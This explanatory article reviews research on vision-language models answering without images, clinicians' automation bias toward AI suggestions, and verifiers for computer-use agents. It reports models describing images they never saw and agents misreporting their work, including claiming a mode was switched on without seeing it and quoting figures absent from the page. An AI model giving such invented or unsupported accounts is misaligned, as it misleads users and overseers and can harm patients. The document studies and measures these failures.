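The researchers propose a filter called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The filter removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and all the models then answer the remaining questions with images. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after the filter.

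| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but many of those questions may have been sound. If three models guessed at random on five-option questions, at least one of them would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean would remove all of these, even if answering them required the image.

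The filter also leaves unusually hard questions, because it keeps only those that a model answered wrongly without the image. A model that gives the same answer with the image is certain to be wrong again. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign that answers found without images had distorted the original ranking. But Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The other two models changed places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, where only 2.0 and 1.1 points separated them after the filter. With about 500 questions or fewer, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

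### Answering without an image and ignoring one

GPT-5.1 answered about 185 more MicroVQA questions correctly with the images than without them, so it must have used them at least some of the time. The Stanford researchers argue that current benchmarks often can't distinguish a model that uses the image from one that answers from the text. They don't claim that GPT-5.1 ignored the images altogether.

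The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a news report on the paper, mentions this limit but also states that the images contributed only 20 to 30% of the models' performance. That figure doesn't follow from the mirage score, because a model may also use the image on questions it could have guessed.

Lotfinia and colleagues make the same objection to removing the image and offer a better test, swapping it. They asked eight models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a given finding was present, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. A model that reads X-rays perfectly will always keep its answer if the new X-ray has the same correct answer and change it if the correct answer is the opposite. The table gives the results for four of the models, counting only questions that each had answered correctly with the original X-ray.

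| Model | Correct answers kept with no image | Answers changed, same correct answer | Answers changed, opposite correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0% (declined every question) | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.3% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 86.0% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

Without an image, Gemma declined every question, while Qwen gave the same correct answer as before in 64% of cases. Yet when given X-rays, the two models responded to the swaps in much the same way. Qwen clearly used the image when it had one, so its answers without one don't show that it ignored the image. The objection is therefore right, at least for Qwen.

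But some models ignore the image entirely or almost entirely. Mistral changed its answer about equally often whether or not it should have. A fifth model, LLaVA-Med-7B, built for medical images, answered "yes" to every question. Over the whole set, Mistral scored 46.6% and LLaVA-Med 47.9%, both lower than the 55.3% scored by a language model given only the question.

Even the three models that used the image kept about half of their originally correct answers after a swapped X-ray had made those answers wrong. They may have relied on the text or misread the second X-ray, and the test doesn't separate these errors. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

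### Looking for mirages while the image is present

*Mirage Probes*, from June 2026, searches a model's hidden states for signs that the model is answering without using the image it was given. The researchers had two open-weight models answer each question with and without its image. They labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like" if the two answers agreed and had very similar wording, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when it had no image, had said that it couldn't answer or needed to see the image. They left out the cases in between.

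The subject of a question could reveal the label, so the researchers also rephrased each question four times and chose pairs with the same image and nearly the same question, where one version had led to a mirage-like answer and the other had not. A probe trained on the hidden states for the answers given with the image predicted the label correctly 72 to 75% of the time on VQA-RAD, against 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that used only the words of the answers was correct 59 to 62% of the time.

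On the two other benchmarks, the probe was right 57 to 68% of the time. One of those results came from a model for which the researchers found only 18 suitable answers.

A different probe, which used the difference between the hidden states with and without the image, reached 96 to 97% on VQA-RAD. This is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the model's answers with and without the image. If the model declined to answer without the image, the probe could detect that directly from the hidden states for that answer.

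The labels are only a proxy, because matching answers don't show that the model ignored the image, and a refusal without the image doesn't show that the model uses the image when it has one. One of the two models is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, apparently the one Lotfinia and colleagues tested. Their swaps suggest that many of its mirage-like answers could have depended on the X-ray.

*Mirage Probes* also proposes that mirages have two causes. The model may answer straight from the text, or it may form a false image in its hidden states and answer from that. The main evidence is that the probe works better on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues, than on benchmarks with more informative questions. But the benchmarks differ in many other ways that could explain this result, and the researchers call the idea a hypothesis. To test it, they would have to change the supposed false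 image in the hidden states and check whether the answer also changes.

### Models released since the paper

Newer models still answer when the image is missing or wrong. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models questions with the right image, a black image, an unrelated image of the same kind, or an image from a different field. When the image was unsuitable, Claude Opus 4.8 still answered 76% of the time, Kimi K3 92% and GPT-5.4 97%. The paper's own "mirage rate" is lower and can't exceed 75%, because it counts these answers as a share of all inputs, including the quarter that had the right image.

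These rates may be somewhat too high, because the judge checked only whether an answer expressed uncertainty. A confident reply that the picture showed a cat and not an X-ray might have counted as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their judge a description of the image the model had received. Before any special training, their models still produced mirages for 45 to 88% of the unsuitable inputs.

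Some models do much better when asked to check the image. When Miah and colleagues had the models classify the image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answer the question, the rates fell to 15% for Opus 4.8, 16% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GPT-5.4. These models could evidently detect most of the unsuitable images but didn't mention them unless asked. Several weaker models improved little, and one still accepted every image.

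Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, compared the accuracy of 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with and without images. The benchmark has 1,116 questions about laboratory results, and its designers had removed or revised those that could be answered from the text alone. The models gave 11,102 correct answers in total with the images and 6,570 without, a mirage score of 59%. Some questions are multiple-choice, so this figure also includes lucky guesses. The models were prompted to answer, not to decide whether to answer, so the score doesn't measure how readily they would describe a missing image in ordinary use.

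Developers can train a model to decline to answer when the image doesn't suit the question. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one from another field. The correct response to the last three was to decline. This training, together with an earlier stage that taught the models to match questions with images, reduced the mirage rate on unsuitable inputs to between 3 and 18%. Blank images no longer caused any mirages, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind.

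As a side effect, the models sometimes declined suitable images. When the same model was trained four times with only the random seed changed, it declined between 3.5% and 25% of suitable images, depending on the run. A clinic would have to measure this rate for the particular copy it planned to use.

### When an upload fails

If someone sends a photograph of a mole to a medical app and the upload fails, the app might still pass on the question with a note that one image is attached. The model may then diagnose a melanoma in the same tone as if it had examined the photograph, and the user can't tell from the answer that the image never arrived. A false diagnosis would at least prompt a visit to a doctor. A normal report on a missing X-ray could be worse, because nobody would have a reason to check it.

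The Stanford researchers found that models detected a missing image more often when used through the companies' chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces (APIs) that other software uses. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message seemed to remove this advantage. Applications that add such a note automatically would therefore be most at risk when an upload fails.

The app can prevent this error by checking, before it sends the question, that a file is attached, that the file opens and that the picture isn't blank. Miah and colleagues' program caught nearly all blank and noise images from simple pixel statistics, without running the model that would answer the question.

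A scan from the wrong patient is much harder to catch. Miah and colleagues also measured how well each image matched its question, using a separate network that compares pictures with text. On ReXVQA, this measure was no better than chance at telling the right chest X-ray from an unrelated one. The model may read the unrelated X-ray correctly and still give the wrong answer for the patient, much as an agent can correctly read an outdated screenshot. To prevent that, the software would have to compare the patient number on the image file with the one on the request.

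## Clinicians reviewing wrong AI suggestions

Software can check that a scan has arrived and belongs to the right patient. If the model misreads the scan, the patient usually depends on a clinician to notice. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it, which is known as automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how automation bias affected 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Radiologists assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, which indicates how suspicious it looks. Here, each mammogram came with a category suggested by a purported AI system, but the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

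| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But all three groups also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying the AI.

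The difference between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out, so part of the difference comes from the help that correct suggestions gave them. The columns also cover different mammograms, and some may have been harder to read than others.

The researchers chose the 30% error rate, which was not taken from any product. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists would rate 0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8 = 62% of mammograms correctly. If the software were wrong only 5% of the time, and they followed its errors just as readily, they would rate 77% correctly. The experiment therefore shows how easily a wrong suggestion can sway a radiologist, but not how many patients it harms. The size of the effect also varies between studies. Readers in a Milan experiment followed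 deliberately wrong advice in around one-third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### False alarms

A wrong suggestion can be a false alarm, which leads to needless tests, or false reassurance, which leads to missed disease. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of brain arteries twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial detection program and once without. In half of the scans, the program had marked something harmless that can look much like an aneurysm, such as a looping vessel or the funnel-shaped origin of a small artery.

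Three trainees with at most a year in neuroradiology rated the harmless spots "certainly not" an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 with its marks on the scan. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the marks, compared with 9 times without them. The number of "certainly not" ratings fell from 18 to 14 for three general radiologists and stayed at 19 for three specialists in neuroradiology. Dratsch and colleagues likewise found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too alarming.

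Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Sharper images would not help in such a case, because the radiologist has read the scan correctly but reports something else.

### False reassurance

Experience seems to protect clinicians less when the software misses a disease. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with prompts from a commercial system. Half of the readers had at least 14 years of experience.

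On the 14 cancers the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 mammograms of healthy women where the system had marked something suspicious, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study, includes an example that may explain why false alarms made readers less suspicious. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the system displayed three prompts, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The readers may have found the low scores reassuring, although the study counted the prompts as false alarms.

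The order of the two rounds could also have affected the results. All the readers used AI in the second round, and if they had become less willing by then to call women back for tests, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by having each radiologist read half the scans with AI and half without in each session.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes to see whether they searched less carefully. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search. But a 6% drop in the rate seems small compared with the loss of nearly half their sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because there was no prompt. Counting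 how often each reader's gaze landed on the cancer would help distinguish between these explanations.

Clinicians probably revise their readings after seeing an AI's output both because they notice something they missed and because they defer to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for such revisions. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

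A pathology study found both false reassurance and a net benefit from AI. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists examine 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without a model's diagnosis. Invasive cancer was present in 39 of the slides, which gave 312 readings of cancer slides in each condition. The pathologists missed the cancer in about 54 of these readings without AI and in 35 with it.

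In 19 of those 35 readings, the model had missed the cancer too. In five of the 19, the pathologist had diagnosed it correctly without AI. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues attribute such reversals to over-reliance on the model, although pathologists' diagnoses also vary from one reading to the next. Even if the model caused all five, total misses still fell by about 19.

### Editing a draft report

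A model that drafts the whole report makes dozens of suggestions at once. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study, compared two starting points for reports on 20 chest CT scans. Three readers, one radiologist and two trainees, edited either a template in which every finding is normal or a simulated AI draft. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and plant one to three errors, including missed and invented findings, in half of them.

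The readers' median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An experienced radiologist checked the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in those that began as AI drafts and 0.38 in the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

The readers must have removed many of the planted errors. Of the 30 reports written from AI drafts, about 15 started from a draft with at least one error, and the signed reports contained about eight significant errors in all. But some planted errors may have been minor, and the readers may have added new ones. Acosta and colleagues don't report which planted errors survived, or whether missed findings survived more often than invented ones.

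Their display would have made missed findings harder to catch. The software highlighted every statement of an abnormality in the draft, whether true or false. An invented effusion would stand out, while a missed one would appear as an unmarked sentence saying there was no effusion. The comparison with the template is fair in that radiologists who use templates also start from a text that lists every disease as absent, but they know that text isn't based on an examination of the patient.

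*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues on a different task, proofreading. They used 200 radiology reports with planted errors such as omissions, insertions and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior radiologists caught 80.0%. People in such a test presumably expect errors, so they may read more critically than a radiologist who has signed 50 good drafts that day.

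*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes that software had drafted from recordings of appointments in ordinary clinical work. Of 960 notes with data on editing, doctors left 14.9% unchanged, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. A correct note needs no changes, so these figures don't show that the doctors were careless. Measuring their care would require knowing how many errors the drafts contained.

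### Why an expected error is hard to notice

A radiologist can check the statement "small effusion on the left" in a draft report by looking at the left lung. If the draft leaves out a nodule, the text doesn't indicate where to look, so she has to search the whole scan as if there were no draft. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, also says that to catch an omission, the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A sentence such as "no pneumothorax" does give the radiologist something to check, but it is one of many routine sentences and is nearly always true.

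People also miss a larger share of rare findings than of common ones, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that misses increase as a disease becomes rarer among the scans a person reads. The effect is partly reasonable. Suppose a shadow on a mammogram is 19 times as likely with cancer as without it. If half of the women have cancer, the shadow makes cancer 95% likely. If only one in 200 has it, the odds are 19:199, and the probability is about 9%. A reader who demands the same certainty in both settings will miss a larger share of the cancers where cancer is rare.

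*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) provides some evidence of this from mammography. Three radiologists reread 758 mammograms from routine screening in Sweden, half of them from women who had cancer or developed it within two years. The table compares the decisions made in routine screening, where cancer is rare, with those of the three radiologists, first without AI and then with it. The last column gives the balanced accuracy calculated from the paper's figures.

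| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 61% | 98% | 80% |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% | 74% |
| Half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% | 80% |

Nobody had told the three radiologists how common cancer was among these mammograms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that it was common and became more willing to call women back. But comparing them with the original readers isn't a controlled test of prevalence, because the original readers were different people and also had information about past biopsies and symptoms. That information may explain why the original readers' balanced accuracy was higher than that of the three radiologists without AI.

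Adding AI moved the radiologists back towards the cautious habits of routine screening, probably because an earlier study had set the system's threshold to match the average radiologist's specificity in that setting. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it. They withdrew their suspicion in deference to the AI in about a quarter of cases where they had noted one suspicious sign, but in only 2 to 7% of cases where they had noted three or more. Someone applying Bayes' rule would also defer more when they had less evidence of their own, provided the AI is usually right.

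The prevalence effect may apply to the model's errors as well as to diseases. As models improve, reviewers see fewer errors and may become worse at catching them. In a made-up example, 10% of drafts contain a serious error and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, so 2% of signed reports are wrong. If a better model makes serious errors in only 2% of drafts but the reviewer now catches 40% of them, 1.2% of signed reports are wrong. Patients are still better off, but the review catches half as many errors as it would have at the earlier 80% rate.

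A third difficulty is that the reviewer and the model often expect the same thing. Report generators learn from radiologists' reports, so they tend to leave out what radiologists leave out. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found omissions in 6 of 50 AI-drafted notes for patients leaving an emergency department. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same patients, and 21 of their 36 notes on those six cases left out the same item as the AI draft. The paper infers that the omitted items weren't important. Whether or not they were, a physician who would have left out the same item has little reason to notice that it's missing.

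The same audit found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it from their notes, and the least experienced one kept it. This fits the explanation above, but one case isn't enough to establish that people catch fabrications more easily than omissions.

None of these experiments tests whether plausible errors survive review more often than implausible ones of equal severity. A fair test would plant both kinds in draft reports on the same scans and count how many of each remained after editing. For example, the plausible error could be a denial of a small tumour, and the implausible one an equally serious statement that doesn't fit the patient. *ReXErr* (2024) describes a method for planting realistic errors in chest X-ray reports, which could be used to write such drafts. The claim that people overlook errors because they expect them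 is therefore a reasonable inference that has not been tested directly.

### When the reviewer and the model miss the same finding

Shared difficulties reduce the value of a second look. Let *p* be the share of abnormalities that the model misses and *q* the share that the reviewer misses. If the two kinds of miss are independent, both will miss a share *pq*. If they have a correlation *r*, the share is

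missed by both = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

The second term follows from the definition of correlation. It is zero if the misses are unrelated and grows as the model and the reviewer miss more of the same cases.

If a model and the radiologist reviewing its output each miss 20% of abnormalities, and their misses are independent, they will both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of abnormalities. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. Of every 100 abnormalities, the radiologist still misses 20, but she misses 60% of those the model missed (12 out of 20) and 10% of the rest (8 out of 80). We therefore can't tell from her overall detection rate of 80% how many of the model's misses she will catch.

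In the pathology study, the model missed 6 of the 39 cancer slides (15.4%), and the pathologists, working with AI, missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings (11.2%). If these misses had been independent, both would have missed the cancer in about 1.7% of the readings. Both missed it in 19 of the 312 (6.1%), which gives a rough estimate of about 0.38 for the correlation between the model's misses and the pathologists' misses. The pathologists missed the cancer in 40% of the readings where the model had also missed it and in 6% of the others.

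This correlation arises partly because some slides are hard for anyone. The six that the model got wrong had problems such as crushed tissue or cuts at an awkward angle. In 14 of the 19 joint misses, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so difficulty explains most of them. The model's suggestion can also add to the correlation by changing the reviewer's mind.

Taib and colleagues' results suggest that this influence can be larger. On the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median miss rate was 29% without AI and 61% with it. At those rates, if an AI missed 20% of cancers, the share of all cancers missed by both the AI and the reader would rise from about 6% to about 12%. These figures are rough because they are based on 14 cancers that the researchers selected and on the round that always came second.

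### Better results overall

Relying on a program's suggestions also helps readers when the suggestions are right. In the aneurysm study, the inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without the program and all of them with it. The nine radiologists together improved from 88% to 97%, with no change in overall specificity. But the researchers had selected scans to show the program's correct detections and false alarms, so the results don't show what happens when it overlooks an aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed that the developers had tuned the program to miss very little, and they weren't much concerned about that risk.

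MASAI, a randomised trial of mammography screening in Sweden, gives much stronger evidence of benefit. More than 105,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the usual way, by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

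If the radiologists had often accepted false reassurance from the AI, more cancers should have come to light between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, and AI was no worse in the statistical analysis. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It also compared two complete procedures, so it doesn't show how often a wrong suggestion misled a radiologist, because the procedure with AI could have caused some misses while preventing more.

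The balance may differ in other kinds of work. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists diagnosed brain MRI cases from written findings. AI support changed 128 of 500 diagnoses, improving 104 and worsening 24. But Sánchez also cites a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access apparently made too little use of good advice, so a general warning to distrust AI could make diagnoses worse.

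### Reading first, and other precautions

Clinicians can take the precaution of forming an opinion before they see the AI's. Radiologists in the MASAI trial did a version of this, reading each mammogram first without the system's marks and then with them, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). This may be one reason the trial went well, but the trial had no comparison group that saw the marks from the start.

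*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's feedback affected 94 student and qualified radiographers, the people who take X-rays. The participants judged images of arms and hands, then saw the model's heatmap and diagnosis and could change their minds. The model was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong, nor among students when the X-ray showed disease. Here too, nobody saw the model's answer first, so the study can't show how much judging first protects against the model's errors.

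Reading the images before seeing the AI's marks also takes longer. In the aneurysm study, the radiologists looked at the marks first, and their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Doing a full reading without the marks and then looking again with them would probably use up most of the time saved. Hospitals that buy AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists may be reluctant to lose that time.

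The AI can instead check the report after the radiologist has finished it. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes a system that compares each X-ray with the completed report to find anything the radiologist left out. Among 25,104 chest X-rays, reviewers confirmed clinically relevant missed findings in 0.1%, or about 25. This way, the AI can't influence the first reading, and a finding it overlooks leaves the radiologist no worse off. But someone has to review its alerts, and the radiologist has to write the report without a draft, so there is less time to save.

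Another approach is to tell clinicians more about how far to trust a suggestion. In a news report from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposes displaying the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Other studies suggest that these measures may not be enough. All six cancer slides that the pathologists and their model both missed had a low confidence score, and the less experienced pathologists followed the model anyway. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians with training in AI. Accountability can also lead to wrong decisions, as it did for the radiologists who felt obliged to follow up harmless findings.

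Developers can also adjust the system to miss fewer cancers, though it will then raise more false alarms. Taib and colleagues recommend this for mammography because their readers dismissed false alarms fairly well. They add that the change shouldn't increase the number of prompts, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold would normally add prompts, so a more accurate model is the better solution. The trainees in the aneurysm study were also much more easily alarmed than these experienced readers, so a setting that suits specialists might lead to many needless tests elsewhere.

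Clinicians are sometimes more likely to correct a wrong opinion from an AI than one from a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold, and the second readers' scepticism only partly made up for its lower accuracy.

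## Checking an agent's claim that the task is done

A radiologist who doubts a draft report can look at the scan again, but the user of a computer-use agent usually gets only a written summary and perhaps the final screen. The summary may list every requested change even if the agent missed one, and the final screen may be an ordinary desktop that would look the same either way.

People who can't see the screen depend even more on the agent's account. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent called OLLA on their own Windows computers for three weeks. It gave audio feedback after each action and again when the model signalled that it was done. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, such as Word and Excel. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34%, in which it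 got through an average of 68% of the required steps before it went wrong. These partial failures are probably hard to notice by ear, because most of the feedback describes actions that really happened.

In one run, the user asked the agent to save a Word file as a PDF. The agent opened the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. If it then signalled that it was done, the audio might not have revealed that there was no PDF. To check, the user would have had to search the folder with a screen reader, which takes some of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

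Some of the agent's errors came from following its expectations instead of the screen. In 17% of its unsuccessful runs, it relied on a familiar procedure that didn't fit. For example, when asked to insert a comment, it went to Word's Review tab, the location given in Microsoft's instructions, although the option was under Home. In 11% of unsuccessful runs, it chose a common default, such as normal margins when the user wanted custom ones. In another margin task, it reported that Word had no matching option. A sighted user could check that claim by glancing at the menu.

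Four annotators judged whether each command had succeeded, so the success rates don't measure how often participants noticed a failure. A few must have noticed some, because they stopped giving the agent the kinds of tasks it had repeatedly failed. Several participants wanted the agent to explain its plans and ask for confirmation before any action that would be hard to undo.

### Judging a run from its screenshots

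The user could instead have a verifier check the agent's work. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft Research's Universal Verifier. It uses a language model to judge web tasks from the agent's actions, screenshots and final answer.

The model first writes a list of success criteria from the user's instruction alone. An early version wrote and scored the criteria in one step, and tended to choose lenient criteria that the agent had already met. It also added requirements the user hadn't given. When a user asked for a concert and some songs by the performers, it marked the agent down for leaving out ticket prices and web links.

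The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each, up to five in a typical run. Some earlier judges gave the model dozens of screenshots at once, which made a brief but important change easy to miss. Others used only the last few screenshots, which might not show that change.

Next, the model scores the criteria twice, first from the agent's written record and then with the screenshots. If it had the screenshots from the start, it might use them to justify a claim the agent had made without any basis. A difference between the two scores suggests that the agent may have invented something. When the agent's claims and the screenshots disagree, the model goes by the screenshots. One agent reported that an image-captioning method had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier caught the error because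 the agent's screenshots showed the correct figure.

Finally, the model checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and judges whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It scores the agent's conduct separately, so an agent that stops at a login page and reports the obstacle can get full marks for conduct even though the task counts as failed.

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. People had labelled 140 runs for Microsoft and 106 for Browserbase, a browser company. The table gives the share of failed runs that each judge accepted (the false-positive rate) and the share of successful runs that it rejected.

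| Judge and model | Failed runs accepted (Microsoft) | Successful runs rejected (Microsoft) | Failed runs accepted (Browserbase) | Successful runs rejected (Browserbase) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

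In the paper's main comparison, the earlier judges had false-positive rates of at least 45% and 22%, and the new one had rates of 1 to 8%, but the earlier judges used older models. With GPT-5.2, their rates on the Microsoft runs fell to 10% and 7%, though they also rejected more successful runs. The 8% is a better guide to the new judge's performance than the 1%, which came from the Microsoft runs that its developers had used to refine it. All 246 runs came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, and a stronger agent's failures may be harder to detect.

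If an agent failed half of 100 tasks, the Browserbase rates imply that the Universal Verifier would accept 4 of the 50 failed runs and about 34 of the 50 successful ones, so about 10% of the runs it accepted would be failures. For WebVoyager with GPT-4o, the figure would be 41%.

An agent's measured success rate also depends on the judge. On WebVoyager's own test tasks, the WebVoyager judge passed 90.6% of GPT-5's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%. For Fara-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. The true rates probably lie in between, because the Universal Verifier wrongly rejects many successes.

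### How closely the verifier agrees with people

Two judges who both reject most runs will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Pairs of Browserbase annotators agreed on 79.6% of the runs. Given how often they passed a run, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance, so their kappa was (0.796 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.57.

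During development, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of about 0.7 with the human labels on the Microsoft runs. In the main comparison, its kappa was 0.64 on those runs and 0.58 on the Browserbase runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other.

However, the 0.58 comes from labels that the annotators settled on after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against their original labels, kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the annotators themselves. Nearly all the disagreement was about runs that people had passed. The verifier rejected 62% of these, but accepted only 5% of the runs that people had failed. The false-positive rate is therefore low even against the original labels, but the claim of human-level agreement depends on people having seen the verdict.

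### People also miss failed runs

After reading the verifier's reasons, the annotators changed 34 of about 205 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. The agreement figures imply that about 155 of the final judgements were failures, and about a fifth of these had initially been successes. Some annotators may have deferred to the machine, as clinicians sometimes do, but one described specific mistakes. In a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, the agent had set the right filters but overlooked a cheaper car in the results. In another task, the agent had filled in likely services at UPS parcel locations, although no screenshot showed them, and the annotator had accepted them because they sounded like normal UPS services.

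These annotators had the full record of the run and were looking for failures. A user with only the summary would probably miss more, although users know better what they wanted. Rosset and colleagues also had an expert review 30 runs that annotators on another project, AgentRewardBench, had labelled successful. The expert judged eight of them failures, perhaps partly because of stricter standards.

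### Inspecting the machine itself

Sometimes even a careful reader of the screenshots can't tell whether a task succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on Do Not Disturb mode on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opened the notification panel, found the switch and tried to click it. The panel then closed, because it had timed out or the click had missed. The next screenshot showed only the desktop, so the agent couldn't see whether the switch was on. It reported the usual result of a click, that the mode was on.

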